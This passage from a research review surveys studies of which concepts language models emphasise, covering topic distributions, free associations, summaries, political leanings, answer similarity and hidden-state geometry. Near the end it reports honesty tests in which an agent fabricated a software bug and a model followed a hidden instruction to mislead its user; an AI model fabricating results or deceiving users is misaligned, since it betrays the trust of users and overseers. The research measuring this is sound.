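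The choice of prompts could also have produced the differences. To check this, the researchers split the prompts into two halves, each with the same mix of styles, and compared the resulting distributions of subjects, $P$ and $Q$, by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The divergence, calculated with logarithms to base 2, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no subject in common. A model that writes half mathematics and half fiction has a divergence of 0.31 from one that writes only mathematics. The average divergence between a family's responses to one half of the prompts and its responses to the other half was only 0.064.

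The style of prompt mattered more. Prompts such as "This article presents," led to more medicine and biology, while conversational openings and bare punctuation led to more mathematics and programming. The percentages in the table are averages over one mix of styles, so another mix would give different percentages.

Models of the same family mostly wrote about the same things, with the exception of DeepSeek's two models. The divergence between the two GPT-OSS models was 0.06, about the same as between the two halves of the prompts, although one model has six times as many parameters as the other. Kwon and Zou also trained a classifier to identify the source of a single text from its embedding. It identified the right model for 49.6% of texts and the right family for 80.4%. Always answering "Qwen" would have given the right family for about 44%.

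All 16 models had gone through both pretraining and post-training, so the study can't show which of the two produced the differences. Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen's exam questions reflect a large number of exam questions in its training data. That is plausible, but Qwen's developers don't publish enough about their data for anyone to check.

### Writing about a subject and being good at it

Less than 0.2% of GPT-OSS's unprompted texts were about law, the lowest share of any model family. Yet Kwon and Zou note that GPT-OSS does not necessarily do worse than the others on legal benchmarks. A benchmark question supplies the legal subject, while the unprompted share measures how often a model writes about law on its own. A model could therefore have excellent legal knowledge but almost never use it unless asked.

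For the same reason, the unprompted shares are a limited guide to ordinary chat. When Kwon and Zou put the template back, a prompt such as "Let's think step by step." usually produced a short question about what the user had in mind. GPT-OSS's preference for competitive programming is a real property of the model, but the chat format hides it from most users.

Chat models can still show the effects of chat training when the chat template is left out. Polite phrases such as "feel free to" and "let me know" appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's repetitive texts and 26.9% of GPT-OSS's, but only 0.6% of DeepSeek's. Some of what looks like spontaneous emphasis evidently comes from that training.

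### Free associations

Psychologists have long studied how people connect concepts by giving them a cue word and asking for the first words that come to mind. Free-association norms record how often people give each response to each cue. The largest set in English, the Small World of Words, has 12,282 cues, each answered by 100 people who gave three responses apiece.

Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024), in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, built a counterpart from three models: Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku. They gave each model every cue 100 times and asked for three words each time. The prompt included one example, the cue "sea" with the answers "water, beach, sun". This method uses the second measure of salience, strength of association, with two differences. The researchers count answers instead of reading probabilities, and they don't compare the results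 with a neutral text.

After cleaning the data, they had 11,545 cues. They linked each cue to all its responses to form a network.

| Source | Different responses overall | Links | Links per cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 116,640 | 1,164,026 | 101 |
| Llama 3 | 105,367 | 770,458 | 67 |
| Mistral | 41,369 | 417,697 | 36 |
| Haiku | 15,275 | 77,698 | 7 |

Haiku produced about a fifteenth as many links per cue as people did. Some of the other models' variety is noise. Mistral, for example, often answered "input" or "output", words it had apparently picked up from the prompt. Abramski and colleagues removed links that occurred only once and responses missing from WordNet, a large dictionary database. After this filtering, Llama 3's network still had more words than the human one (38,987 compared with 24,308), so its variety was not just garbled text, although some of the remaining words may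 have been senseless answers.

Abramski and colleagues did not report the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Without it, readers can't tell how much the differences in the table are due to the models rather than to this setting.

### Which answer comes first, and how many follow

The temperature $T$ divides every logit before the softmax step:

$$p_T(w) = \frac{e^{\text{logit}_w/T}}{\sum_v e^{\text{logit}_v/T}}$$

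For the text "The cat" in the two-number model, this gives:

| Temperature | "meowed" | "slept" | "barked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 0.1% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

The three words are in the same order in every row because temperature changes how much more likely the top token is than the others, but not which token is on top. Two models can therefore differ in which concept comes first, in how varied the following concepts are, or in both, and temperature affects only the variety.

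Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, separated the two. They took 490 cues from the Small World of Words, reused Abramski and colleagues' prompting procedure, and collected 100 runs per cue from each of three models at four temperatures. They analysed only the first response in each run. At a temperature of 1, the cue "beach" gave these results:

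| Source | Share answering "sand" | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 47% | 30 |
| Mistral 7B | 49% | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 1 |

Mistral comes closest to people on both counts. Qwen gives the most common human answer every time and never any of the other 29. The 69% of Llama's answers that were not "sand" were split among only three words, so one of them may have been more common than "sand". The example in the prompt, which links "sea" to "beach", could also have affected the answers to this cue.

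A single cue proves little, so Rodriguez and colleagues defined a general measure of how typical a model's answers are of people's. Let $S(r)$ be the share of people who gave response $r$ to a cue. The standardised strength of $r$ is

$$z(r) = \frac{S(r)-\bar S}{\text{SD}(S)}$$

where the mean $\bar S$ and the standard deviation run over all the different human responses to that cue. A model's typicality is the average of $z$ over its answers, counting repeats.

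Suppose six out of ten people say "sand", two say "sea", one says "sun" and one says "holiday". The strengths are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the standardised strength of "sand" is 1.70. A model that always says "sand" therefore has a typicality of 1.70, while the ten people average 0.82 because four of them gave less common answers. High typicality thus means consistently giving the most common answer, which not everyone in a real group does.

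| Source | Different answers per cue at temperature 0.3 / 1 / 2 | Typicality at temperature 0.3 / 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 / 14.5 / 33.8 | 1.62 / 1.50 / 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 / 6.8 / 27.5 | 2.07 / 1.81 / 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.1 / 1.4 / 2.6 | 2.60 / 2.56 / 2.47 |

No model matches people on both measures at any temperature. Raising the temperature makes Mistral almost as varied as a group of 100 people, but many of its answers are then ones that few or no people would give. Temperature hardly affects Qwen, because its first choice is so much more probable than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to a single prototypical person.

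The averages hide much disagreement over particular cues. Even Qwen's typicality was below zero for some cues, meaning that few people gave its usual answer. The models also tended to answer with more common words than people did. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, Qwen's answers were nearly five times as frequent in Wikipedia as the cues, whereas people's were about as frequent as the cues. But whether a person or a model gave the answer accounted for less than 1% of the variation in this ratio.

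Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that larger models are more uniform, but a comparison of three models can't establish this because Qwen also comes from a different developer, with its own data and post-training. It is safer to conclude that two models may have the same leading association and differ only in how strongly they favour it, for example if "sand" makes up 49% of one model's answers and 100% of the other's.

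### What a summary keeps

Summarising a document, unlike responding to a cue word, requires a model to choose what to leave out of the information it has been given. Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, used summaries to infer what 13 models from the OLMo, Mistral, Llama and GPT-4o families treat as important. The models summarised the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, and the researchers assumed that they would drop the least important information first as the summaries got shorter.

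The documents were abstracts of clinical trials, sections of papers on computational linguistics and astrophysics, and transcripts of meetings. For each type, the researchers drew up between 10 and 21 questions that such a document usually answers, for example which condition a trial treated. They used one model to answer each question from the full document and split the answer into separate claims, and another to check which of these claims a summary supported. The score of question $t$ in summary $s$ is

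$$f(t,s) = \frac{\text{claims in the answer to } t \text{ that } s \text{ supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer to } t}$$

If the full answer has eight claims and the summary supports two, the score is 0.25. A question is salient if its score stays high even in very short summaries.

Ten-word summaries of clinical trials were long enough to cover the focus of the study and the condition. The study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared in summaries of 100 words or more. Only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts included them fairly consistently, so salience did not depend only on what such documents usually contain.

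To compare two models, Trienes and colleagues listed every claim and recorded whether each model's summary included it. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Two runs of the same model agreed with each other at an alpha of about 0.80 on clinical trials and 0.75 on the other documents, which sets a practical ceiling on agreement between two different models. Models from one family did not consistently agree with each other more than with models from other families. Newer and larger models agreed more with GPT-4o-mini. In Kwon and Zou's results, by contrast, family was the main difference between models. Family apparently matters much less once a document supplies the subject matter.

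Trienes and colleagues also asked the models to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5. These ratings were a poor substitute for measuring what the models keep in their summaries. The correlation between the ratings and the scores from the summaries averaged only 0.33, ranging from 0.12 for OLMo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. This is partly because the ratings are unstable. Two sets of ratings from the same model had an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.98 for two sets of scores from summaries.

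The 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because a baseline that selected content at random reached 0.92. Averaging over so many documents makes almost any method look stable, and some questions probably take up more of a typical document than others.

Eighteen experts rated the questions, and the scores derived from the models' summaries had an average correlation of 0.24 with their ratings, only slightly above the 0.22 for the same random baseline. Physicians, for instance, gave the statistical results of a trial 5 out of 5, while one model's score, converted to the same scale, was 2.5. But the experts were rating questions, not writing summaries, and they often disagreed with one another. The average correlation between their ratings was 0.60 for meetings and only 0.16 for astrophysics. The models seem to favour similar content in their summaries, but there is little evidence that experts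 would choose the same content.

### How models describe political figures

Two models could mention the same politician equally often, but one could portray her more favourably. None of the four measures of salience would detect this difference, because they record only how much weight a concept has.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models about 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They worked in two stages because earlier research had found that models give inconsistent answers to direct questions about their opinions. They first asked a model only to describe a person, such as Edward Snowden. They then gave the description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive".

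They also tagged each figure with political positions, such as support for the European Union, using 61 tags in all. For each combination of model and language, they averaged the ratings for each tag to get a list of 61 numbers. The main direction of variation among these lists accounted for 54.7% of the variance and ran roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The second accounted for 11.3% and had criticism of China at one end.

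Both the prompt language and the developer's home region affected how favourable models were to particular figures. Western models were relatively positive about figures who stood for human rights, equality and minority groups. Russian models were comparatively favourable to figures associated with Russia or the Soviet Union, and Chinese models were especially critical of figures opposed to the Chinese state. The largest differences were between Chinese models prompted in Chinese and American models prompted in English. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and the Chinese models to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because both language and region vary in this comparison, it exaggerates the effect of either one alone.

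Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures with progressive views, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those who stressed national sovereignty. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. In China, Alibaba's model was relatively sympathetic to the United States and Europe, while Baidu's was relatively sympathetic to China and Russia. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and their successors may well differ.

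One weakness of the design is that each model rated its own descriptions. A model that rates neutral prose as mildly positive would look more favourable to everyone. Buyl and colleagues corrected for this in some comparisons by subtracting averages, but that would not correct a model that might also misrate descriptions of particular groups. Having one judge rate all the descriptions would have separated differences in what the models wrote from differences in how they rated it.

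The study's title also claims more than the evidence supports. The researchers compared models by their developers' location and company, and did not measure what the creators believe. They say they could not identify the causes because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models. Bladon (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, argues that geopolitical bias originates in post-training and that the language of the prompt amplifies it. That would fit the features for official Chinese positions that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in Qwen and DeepSeek, although finding those features doesn't show when the models acquired them.

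### Similar answers to open questions

There is as much evidence that models resemble one another as that they differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 real chatbot requests that have many good answers, such as requests for a motto or a product description. For 100 of these, they took 50 answers from each of more than 70 models, and they describe 25 of the models in detail. They used an OpenAI embedding model to turn each answer into a vector, and measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine between their vectors.

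When a model answered the same request repeatedly at a temperature of 1, its answers were very similar, with an average cosine similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o at 0.81. Those two models used some of the same wording to describe iPhone cases, including "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models produced an identical nine-word motto for a page about success and wealth.

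In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw a large group that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver.

These similarities are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to the same request would be just because they share a topic. Two people describing an iPhone case will use many of the same words, even if their ideas are very different. Jiang and colleagues give a cosine similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, but only as a reference for the scale.

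*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked in two ways for pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, by clustering the answers and by having a language model label the ideas.

| Pairs of answers | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Same request, different ideas | Median of 0.70 to 0.72 |
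| Same request, two different models | Average of 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Same request, same model | Average above 0.8 in 79% of cases |

Most of the difference between the first and third rows arises because the responses in the third answer the same request. Jiang and colleagues treated a cosine above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but between 20 and 32% of the pairs with different ideas also exceeded it. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so some effect remains. The rows come from different sets of models and requests, which makes the small gap between the second and third only a rough comparison.

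### One river and many smaller streams

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the test with metaphors about time, using 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A language model labelled the metaphors in each of the 750 answers. Of these answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, 18.4% to a sculptor, 16.4% to a pickpocket and 13.6% to a weaver. The figures total more than 100% because 132 answers contained several metaphors.

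They measured variety as the exponential of the entropy of these shares, the same calculation as for effective rank. The result was 6.23, equivalent to about six equally common metaphors. Among the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, it was 1.86, and 85.1% of them used the river. In the answers from 43 other models that Jiang and colleagues had shared, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

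Schaeffer and colleagues take this as evidence against the two-cluster description, and they are right about the weaver. But the concentration on a single idea is, if anything, stronger than the original description implied. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so a metaphor about food or friendship would probably show less agreement.

Neither study measured how often people would choose the river, which is an old comparison that people in a hurry might also choose often. In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett gave standard creativity tests to a range of models and to people, and measured how much the answers varied within each group. The models did well individually, but their answers varied much less than people's did. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for similarities among the models and for differences in how models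 and people structure their answers. They caution that a few creativity tests don't show that models are uniform in all creative work.

In free association, people also gave more varied answers than any of the three models at every temperature Rodriguez and colleagues tried. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that some briefs and prompting strategies made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different models remained similar and focused heavily on digital technology.

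### Why both findings can be true

Models can write about different subjects when nothing guides them and still give similar answers to the same question. The probability that an unprompted model compares time to a river is a product of two factors:

$$p(\text{time as a river}) = p(\text{metaphor about time}) \times p(\text{river} \mid \text{metaphor about time})$$

Suppose that, when no one asks for a metaphor, model A writes one about time in 1% of its texts and model B in 5%, and that both choose the river in 80% of those cases. The river metaphor appears in 0.8% of A's texts and 4% of B's, a fivefold difference. This difference disappears when a user asks for a metaphor about time, because both models then write one and choose the river 80% of the time.

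The results also depend on what the models are compared with. Kwon and Zou compared models with one another, while Wenger and Kenett compared a group of models with a group of people. Four families of models could emphasise clearly different subjects and still, together, cover a narrower range than a few hundred people.

Some of the similarity must come from how models behave in the chat format, not just from the subject of the request. Kwon and Zou gave 14 models the same metaphor request with and without the chat template. With the template, most answers fell into the river and weaver groups that Jiang and colleagues had described. Without it, the answers varied much more and included time as a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

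This evidence is only suggestive, because Kwon and Zou relied on a two-dimensional plot and examples and did not count metaphors. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, such plots captured only 25 to 41% of the variance. A model without the template may also drift off topic because it does not treat the sentence as a request. Still, a narrowing effect from chat training would be consistent with Murthy and colleagues' finding that most of their models lost conceptual diversity after preference training.

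*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists other likely reasons that models give similar answers, including overlapping web data, similar architectures and fine-tuning methods, and the shared objective of predicting the next token. None of the studies of similar answers varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

Models can still produce less common ideas. The 15 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested compared time to 37 things, 26 of which appeared only in answers that listed several metaphors. Most of these lists came from five models, so the other ten may have fewer alternatives available. But Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, without changing the models' weights.

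## Whether differences in geometry explain differences in emphasis

Language models arrange concepts differently in their semantic spaces, and they write about different subjects when a prompt suggests none. The differences in geometry don't necessarily explain the differences in emphasis, because a model's geometry and its emphasis can each change without the other.

### Failures in both directions

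A model's geometry can change while every probability stays the same. For example, stretching the hidden states changes the distances between them, but smaller output vectors can compensate. It would be wrong to infer a difference in emphasis between the two versions from those distances.

Emphasis can also change while the hidden states stay fixed. Suppose three words are equally likely to come next because each has a logit of 0. Adding 1 to one of the logits gives that word a probability of

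$$\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0+e^0} \approx \frac{2.72}{4.72} \approx 0.58$$

instead of 0.33, and no hidden state moves. Some models store a number for each token, called a bias, that has exactly this effect. In general, adding $b$ to a token's logit changes its probability from $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^b}{1-p+p\,e^b}$$

With $b=1$, a probability of 1% becomes 2.7%. A model with such a bias towards "law" would produce the word almost three times as often as another model in contexts where it was unlikely, even if both represented legal concepts identically.

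A model without biases can get the same result by adding one vector $c$ to every final hidden state, if we ignore the rescaling that most models apply before computing the logits:

$$(h+c)\cdot u_w = h\cdot u_w + c\cdot u_w$$

The last term is the same after every text, just like a bias, and CKA misses a uniform shift of this kind.

These examples show only what is possible, so geometry and emphasis could still be correlated in the models that developers actually train. One way to find out is to compare a model's word choices with its hidden states.

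### Comparing word choices with hidden states

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *From Associations to Activations* for eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. They used 5,000 common English nouns and collected more than 17.5 million trials in two tasks.

In the forced-choice task, the model saw a cue and 16 other nouns and had to pick the two most similar or closely related to the cue. Each cue was used in 313 trials, which paired it with each of the other nouns exactly once. In the free-association task, the model saw only the cue and had to give five single words. The researchers repeated this 126 times per cue, so both tasks produced a little over 600 responses for each cue.

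They then counted how often each cue received each response, weighted the counts by pointwise mutual information, and set negative values to zero. The behavioural similarity of two cues is the cosine between their lists of weighted counts. "Dog" and "wolf" are similar if the model tends to give the same responses to both.

To get hidden states for each noun, the researchers placed it in 50 sentences from the web and averaged the results. They also recorded its hidden states in a question about the word's meaning and in the instructions for each task. After mean-centering the vectors, they computed the cosines between them at every layer except the token embeddings. They then used RSA, with an ordinary correlation, to measure how well the behavioural similarities matched the hidden-state similarities.

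They also compared the hidden states with BERT, with FastText (a set of fixed word vectors learned from web text) and with a consensus, which is the average of the hidden-state similarities of the other seven models. The table gives averages over models, and the RSA values are also averaged over layers and contexts.

| Compared with a model's hidden states | RSA | Overlap of 5 nearest neighbours | Overlap of 200 nearest neighbours |
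|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of the other models | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| FastText | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Free association | 0.18 | 0.18 | Below 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

A model's forced-choice answers alone reveal a good deal about its geometry. The match was better for the most common third of the nouns (0.47) than for the least common third (0.37). The match peaked about 30% of the way through the network with the fixed prompts, and about 72% of the way through with the averaged web sentences. But the consensus did much better without using any of the model's own answers. Much of what forced choice reveals may therefore be geometry that all eight models share.

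To isolate what is specific to one model, Schiekiera and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the similarity of two nouns' hidden states, then tested it on held-out noun pairs. FastText, BERT and the consensus together explained 56.9% of the variance. Adding forced choice raised this by 2.2 percentage points on average, and adding free association raised it by 0.2. These gains are about 5% and 0.5% of the 43.1% that the first three predictors left unexplained.

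Even the gain from forced choice depends on mean-centering. It reached 15.9 points for Gemma 2 with the averaged sentences. When the researchers skipped mean-centering, the average gain over all models and contexts fell to 0.4 points, and the gain from free association disappeared.

### Why free association matches less well

Of the two tasks, free association is closer to salience, because the model has to produce concepts instead of choosing them from a list. Its weak match with the hidden states might mean that a model's associations depend little on its geometry. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest instead that the data are too sparse to show the relationship.

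The counts make this plausible. In forced choice, each candidate appears only once per cue, so the roughly 610 usable choices for a cue are all different words, out of 5,000 candidates. Two cues would share about 74 of these words by chance, and they can share more or fewer depending on how alike they are. In free association, the models gave only about 22 different words per cue, from a vocabulary of more than 18,000, so many pairs of cues share no responses and have a similarity of exactly zero. If "sofa" shares no responses with either "lamp" or "volcano", the data can't show that a sofa is more like a lamp than like a volcano.

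The neighbour scores support this account. On the five nearest neighbours, free association does almost as well as forced choice (0.18 compared with 0.20). Close concepts tend to share at least a few responses, so the task can identify them. Free association does much worse on RSA, which depends mostly on more distant pairs. Compressing the free-association data into fewer dimensions also improved the match, as expected if sparseness was part of the problem.

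The instructions may matter too. Forced choice asks which words are most similar or closely related, and the cosine between hidden states measures something very similar. Free association allows any word that "dog" brings to mind, including "leash". The researchers also sampled free associations at random, but normally used the model's most likely answer for forced choice. The study can't show how much each difference contributes.

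Even a perfect match would not show whether differences in geometry explain differences in emphasis, because weighting by pointwise mutual information removes a model's general preference for a word across cues. If a model answered "money" equally often to every cue, the pointwise mutual information between "money" and each cue would be zero. The behavioural similarities would then not reflect "money" at all, although the model clearly favours it. The weighting is still sensible for studying similarity.

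The study also compares each model with itself. To explain why models A and B differ, a researcher would need to correlate the differences between them:

$$\rho\left(S^{\text{hid}}_A - S^{\text{hid}}_B,\; S^{\text{beh}}_A - S^{\text{beh}}_B\right)$$

Here $S^{\text{hid}}$ and $S^{\text{beh}}$ are a model's lists of hidden-state and behavioural similarities for the same pairs of nouns. The researchers have published their code and the models' responses, so others could run this test.

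The eight models differ enough that a classifier could identify which one a noun's similarities came from, with 99.96% accuracy for forced choice and 58.7% for free association, compared with 12.5% by chance. Some of the differences may come from habits unrelated to meaning, such as a preference for words near the start of a list.

### Large variance without a larger role

The share of variance along a concept's direction, the third measure of salience, has a different problem, which is that it can differ greatly from how much the model uses the concept. The two-number model was an invented example of high variance with no effect on the output, but ordinary training can also produce a large gap between variance and use. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed this in networks whose correct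 computation they knew in advance.

They trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones to report two features. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly on new lists, and each feature determined exactly one output, so their roles were equal. The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the hidden states each feature explained, which is essentially

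$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i - W f_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i \rVert^2}$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's value for input $i$, $h_i$ is the mean-centered hidden state, and $W$ is the best linear prediction of one from the other. Just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, according to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*.

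Learning order is one cause of the gap in variance between easy and hard features. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and that feature's variance kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a hard feature can be computed in many ways. A network may represent intermediate steps, such as whether two particular inputs differ, and a regression on the final answer does not count their variance. The gap disappeared when the researchers included every pattern of the four inputs in the regression and trained the hard feature first.

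How often a feature is present also matters. Features present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network learned both perfectly. In transformers trained on artificial English sentences, a noun's identity explained more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural, probably because identity has more possible values. The general pattern had exceptions. With a particular optimiser and moderate dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), the hard feature explained slightly more variance than the easy one.

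The researchers also moved the hidden states along the direction of one feature. This could reverse the network's answer for that feature on every input without changing its answer for the other. The hard feature needed a smaller shift than the easy one, so it looks more salient by this measure, even though the easy feature looks more salient by variance.

Similarity scores for whole networks can be misleading for the same reason. With RSA, two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption, a method of calculating with encrypted data, as an extreme example of how little the visible pattern of a representation may reveal about the computation.

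If legal concepts account for twice the share of variance in one language model as in another, the first model may simply have learned them earlier or seen them more often, and it doesn't necessarily mention them more. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, because minimising squared error favours features with high variance.

Variance can still influence what a network learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the network's hidden states to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. Two base models that give the same answers now might therefore emphasise different concepts after identical fine-tuning if their variance is distributed differently. However, this evidence comes from small classifiers, not language models.

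### Concepts a model is ready to report

Variance is a poor guide to which concepts will appear in a model's answer, and the answer itself omits concepts the model represented but did not express. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) offers an intermediate measure of which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The study examined Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

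Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures the effect of small changes. If the hidden state at one position changes slightly, the final hidden states at that position and all later ones change too. A matrix called the Jacobian describes this effect approximately. The researchers averaged it over many positions and a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

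Here $\ell$ is the layer, $t$ is the position of the change, and $t'$ is the position of its effect. Apart from rescaling, a token's score is the inner product of its output vector and $J_\ell h$. Suppose the remaining layers of a model doubled the species coordinate and discarded the youth coordinate. The hidden state (1, 2) would become (2, 0), giving "barked" a score of 4 and "meowed" a score of −4. Averaging over many texts makes the scores reflect a general readiness to produce a word rather than the word's use in one sentence.

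When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" scored highly just before the answer. Replacing the lens direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" changed the answer to "Rugby". They then split each concept's vector into a combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The combination held only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the five most likely answers in 59% of trials. An equally large change to the remainder did so in 5%. A large language model's reports can therefore also depend on a small share of the variance.

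Researchers could use the J-lens to measure salience inside a model by counting how often a word is among the ten highest scores. For example, while Sonnet 4.5 described its own stream of consciousness, "thinking" was in the top ten for 58% of the examined combinations of position and layer, and "feeling" for 17%.

Such a score doesn't measure how often a model mentions a concept, because a concept can be ready to report without appearing in the answer. In one test, the researchers forced Sonnet 4.5 to begin its answer by choosing an option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" then scored highly, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the forced choice.

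Gurnee and colleagues also compared a post-trained model with its base version. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, "unsafe" and "dangerous" scored highly in the post-trained model while it was still reading the user's message. At the same position, the highest-scoring words in the base model included "pain" and "feels". The two models gave similar answers in these tests, so post-training changed when the concepts became available more than whether they appeared in the answer.

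The study has no comparable result for models from different developers, and the researchers say they don't know how these representations vary with model size. The method does work on models other than Claude. J-lens results for some open models are available online, and *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on an open model.

The standard J-lens has one direction per token, so in a comparison between model families it might measure a concept in one model and miss it in another whose tokenizer splits the word. Researchers would also have to average over the same texts and choose comparable layers.

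A more basic difficulty is that the lens is defined by its effect on the output, so some agreement between J-lens scores and emphasis is guaranteed. Researchers could learn more by testing whether scores from one set of prompts predict how often the models mention each concept in response to other prompts. They could still miss some causes of emphasis, such as a bias added to the logits, which doesn't change the lens directions.

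### Imitating a difference and explaining it

Steering experiments provide causal evidence that a direction can change what a model emphasises. For instance, adding Qwen's feature for official Chinese positions makes the model bring them up. But this does not explain why Qwen and Llama differed before steering.

Suppose model A gives "law" a probability of 0.58 because it has a bias of 1 towards that word, while model B has no bias and gives it 0.33. A researcher could add a vector to model B's hidden states that raised the logit of "law" by 1, and model B would then also give it 0.58. Steering would reproduce the difference even though the hidden states did not cause it.

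A more informative test is to remove the suspected cause from both models and check whether the difference between them disappears. Gurnee and colleagues did this with two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. They interrupted the model during various tasks, asked it to reflect on what it was doing, and trained it to answer with ethical reflections. They then tested the model without interrupting it.

In one test, the model was asked for a progress report after an agent had failed to find a software bug and fabricated one. In another, the model was given a professional role and a hidden instruction to mislead the user. After training, J-lens scores for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" were higher, and the model was more honest. The researchers then removed the directions for 176 such words in the first test and 63 in the second. The table shows dishonesty scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

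| Test | Directions | Before training | After training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | Intact | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Fabricated bug | Removed | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Hidden instruction | Intact | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Hidden instruction | Removed | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Removing the directions eliminated five sixths of the difference in the first test. In the second, it eliminated only about a quarter, because it also made the version without the extra training less honest. The first result is good evidence that the directions carried most of the effect of training, although removing a direction for "honest" might also make an explicit admission harder to write. The same kind of test can give a negative result. Removing directions that many models share changed only about 5% of their answers.

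The experiment still doesn't show that a difference in geometry caused the difference in behaviour. The researchers measured how strongly the model activated certain concepts, but not whether those concepts had moved relative to others. They also tested the model's honesty rather than how often it mentions a range of concepts.

### An experiment that would test the explanation

None of the studies described so far trained models that differ in only one factor, then measured both the positions of many concepts and their salience. Some did part of this. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos measured how a second language moved English concepts, but not how often the models used them. Michaelov and colleagues compared the predictions of different architectures, but not their geometry. Lampinen and colleagues varied the order and frequency of features, but in networks that did not write open-ended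 text.

A researcher could train ten pairs of small language models on the same documents, with the same architecture and tokenizer. In each pair, model A would train on most of the legal texts early and model B would train on them late. The two would start from the same initial weights, and each pair would use a different seed. Word frequencies would be identical, so they could not cause differences in both geometry and emphasis. Both models should finish on the same mixture of texts, or model B might emphasise legal concepts because it had trained on them recently.

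For each of several hundred concepts $c$, the researcher would compute two differences:

$$g_c = 1-\rho_j\big(S_A(c,j),\,S_B(c,j)\big) \qquad\qquad s_c = \left|\log\frac{p_A(c)}{p_B(c)}\right|$$

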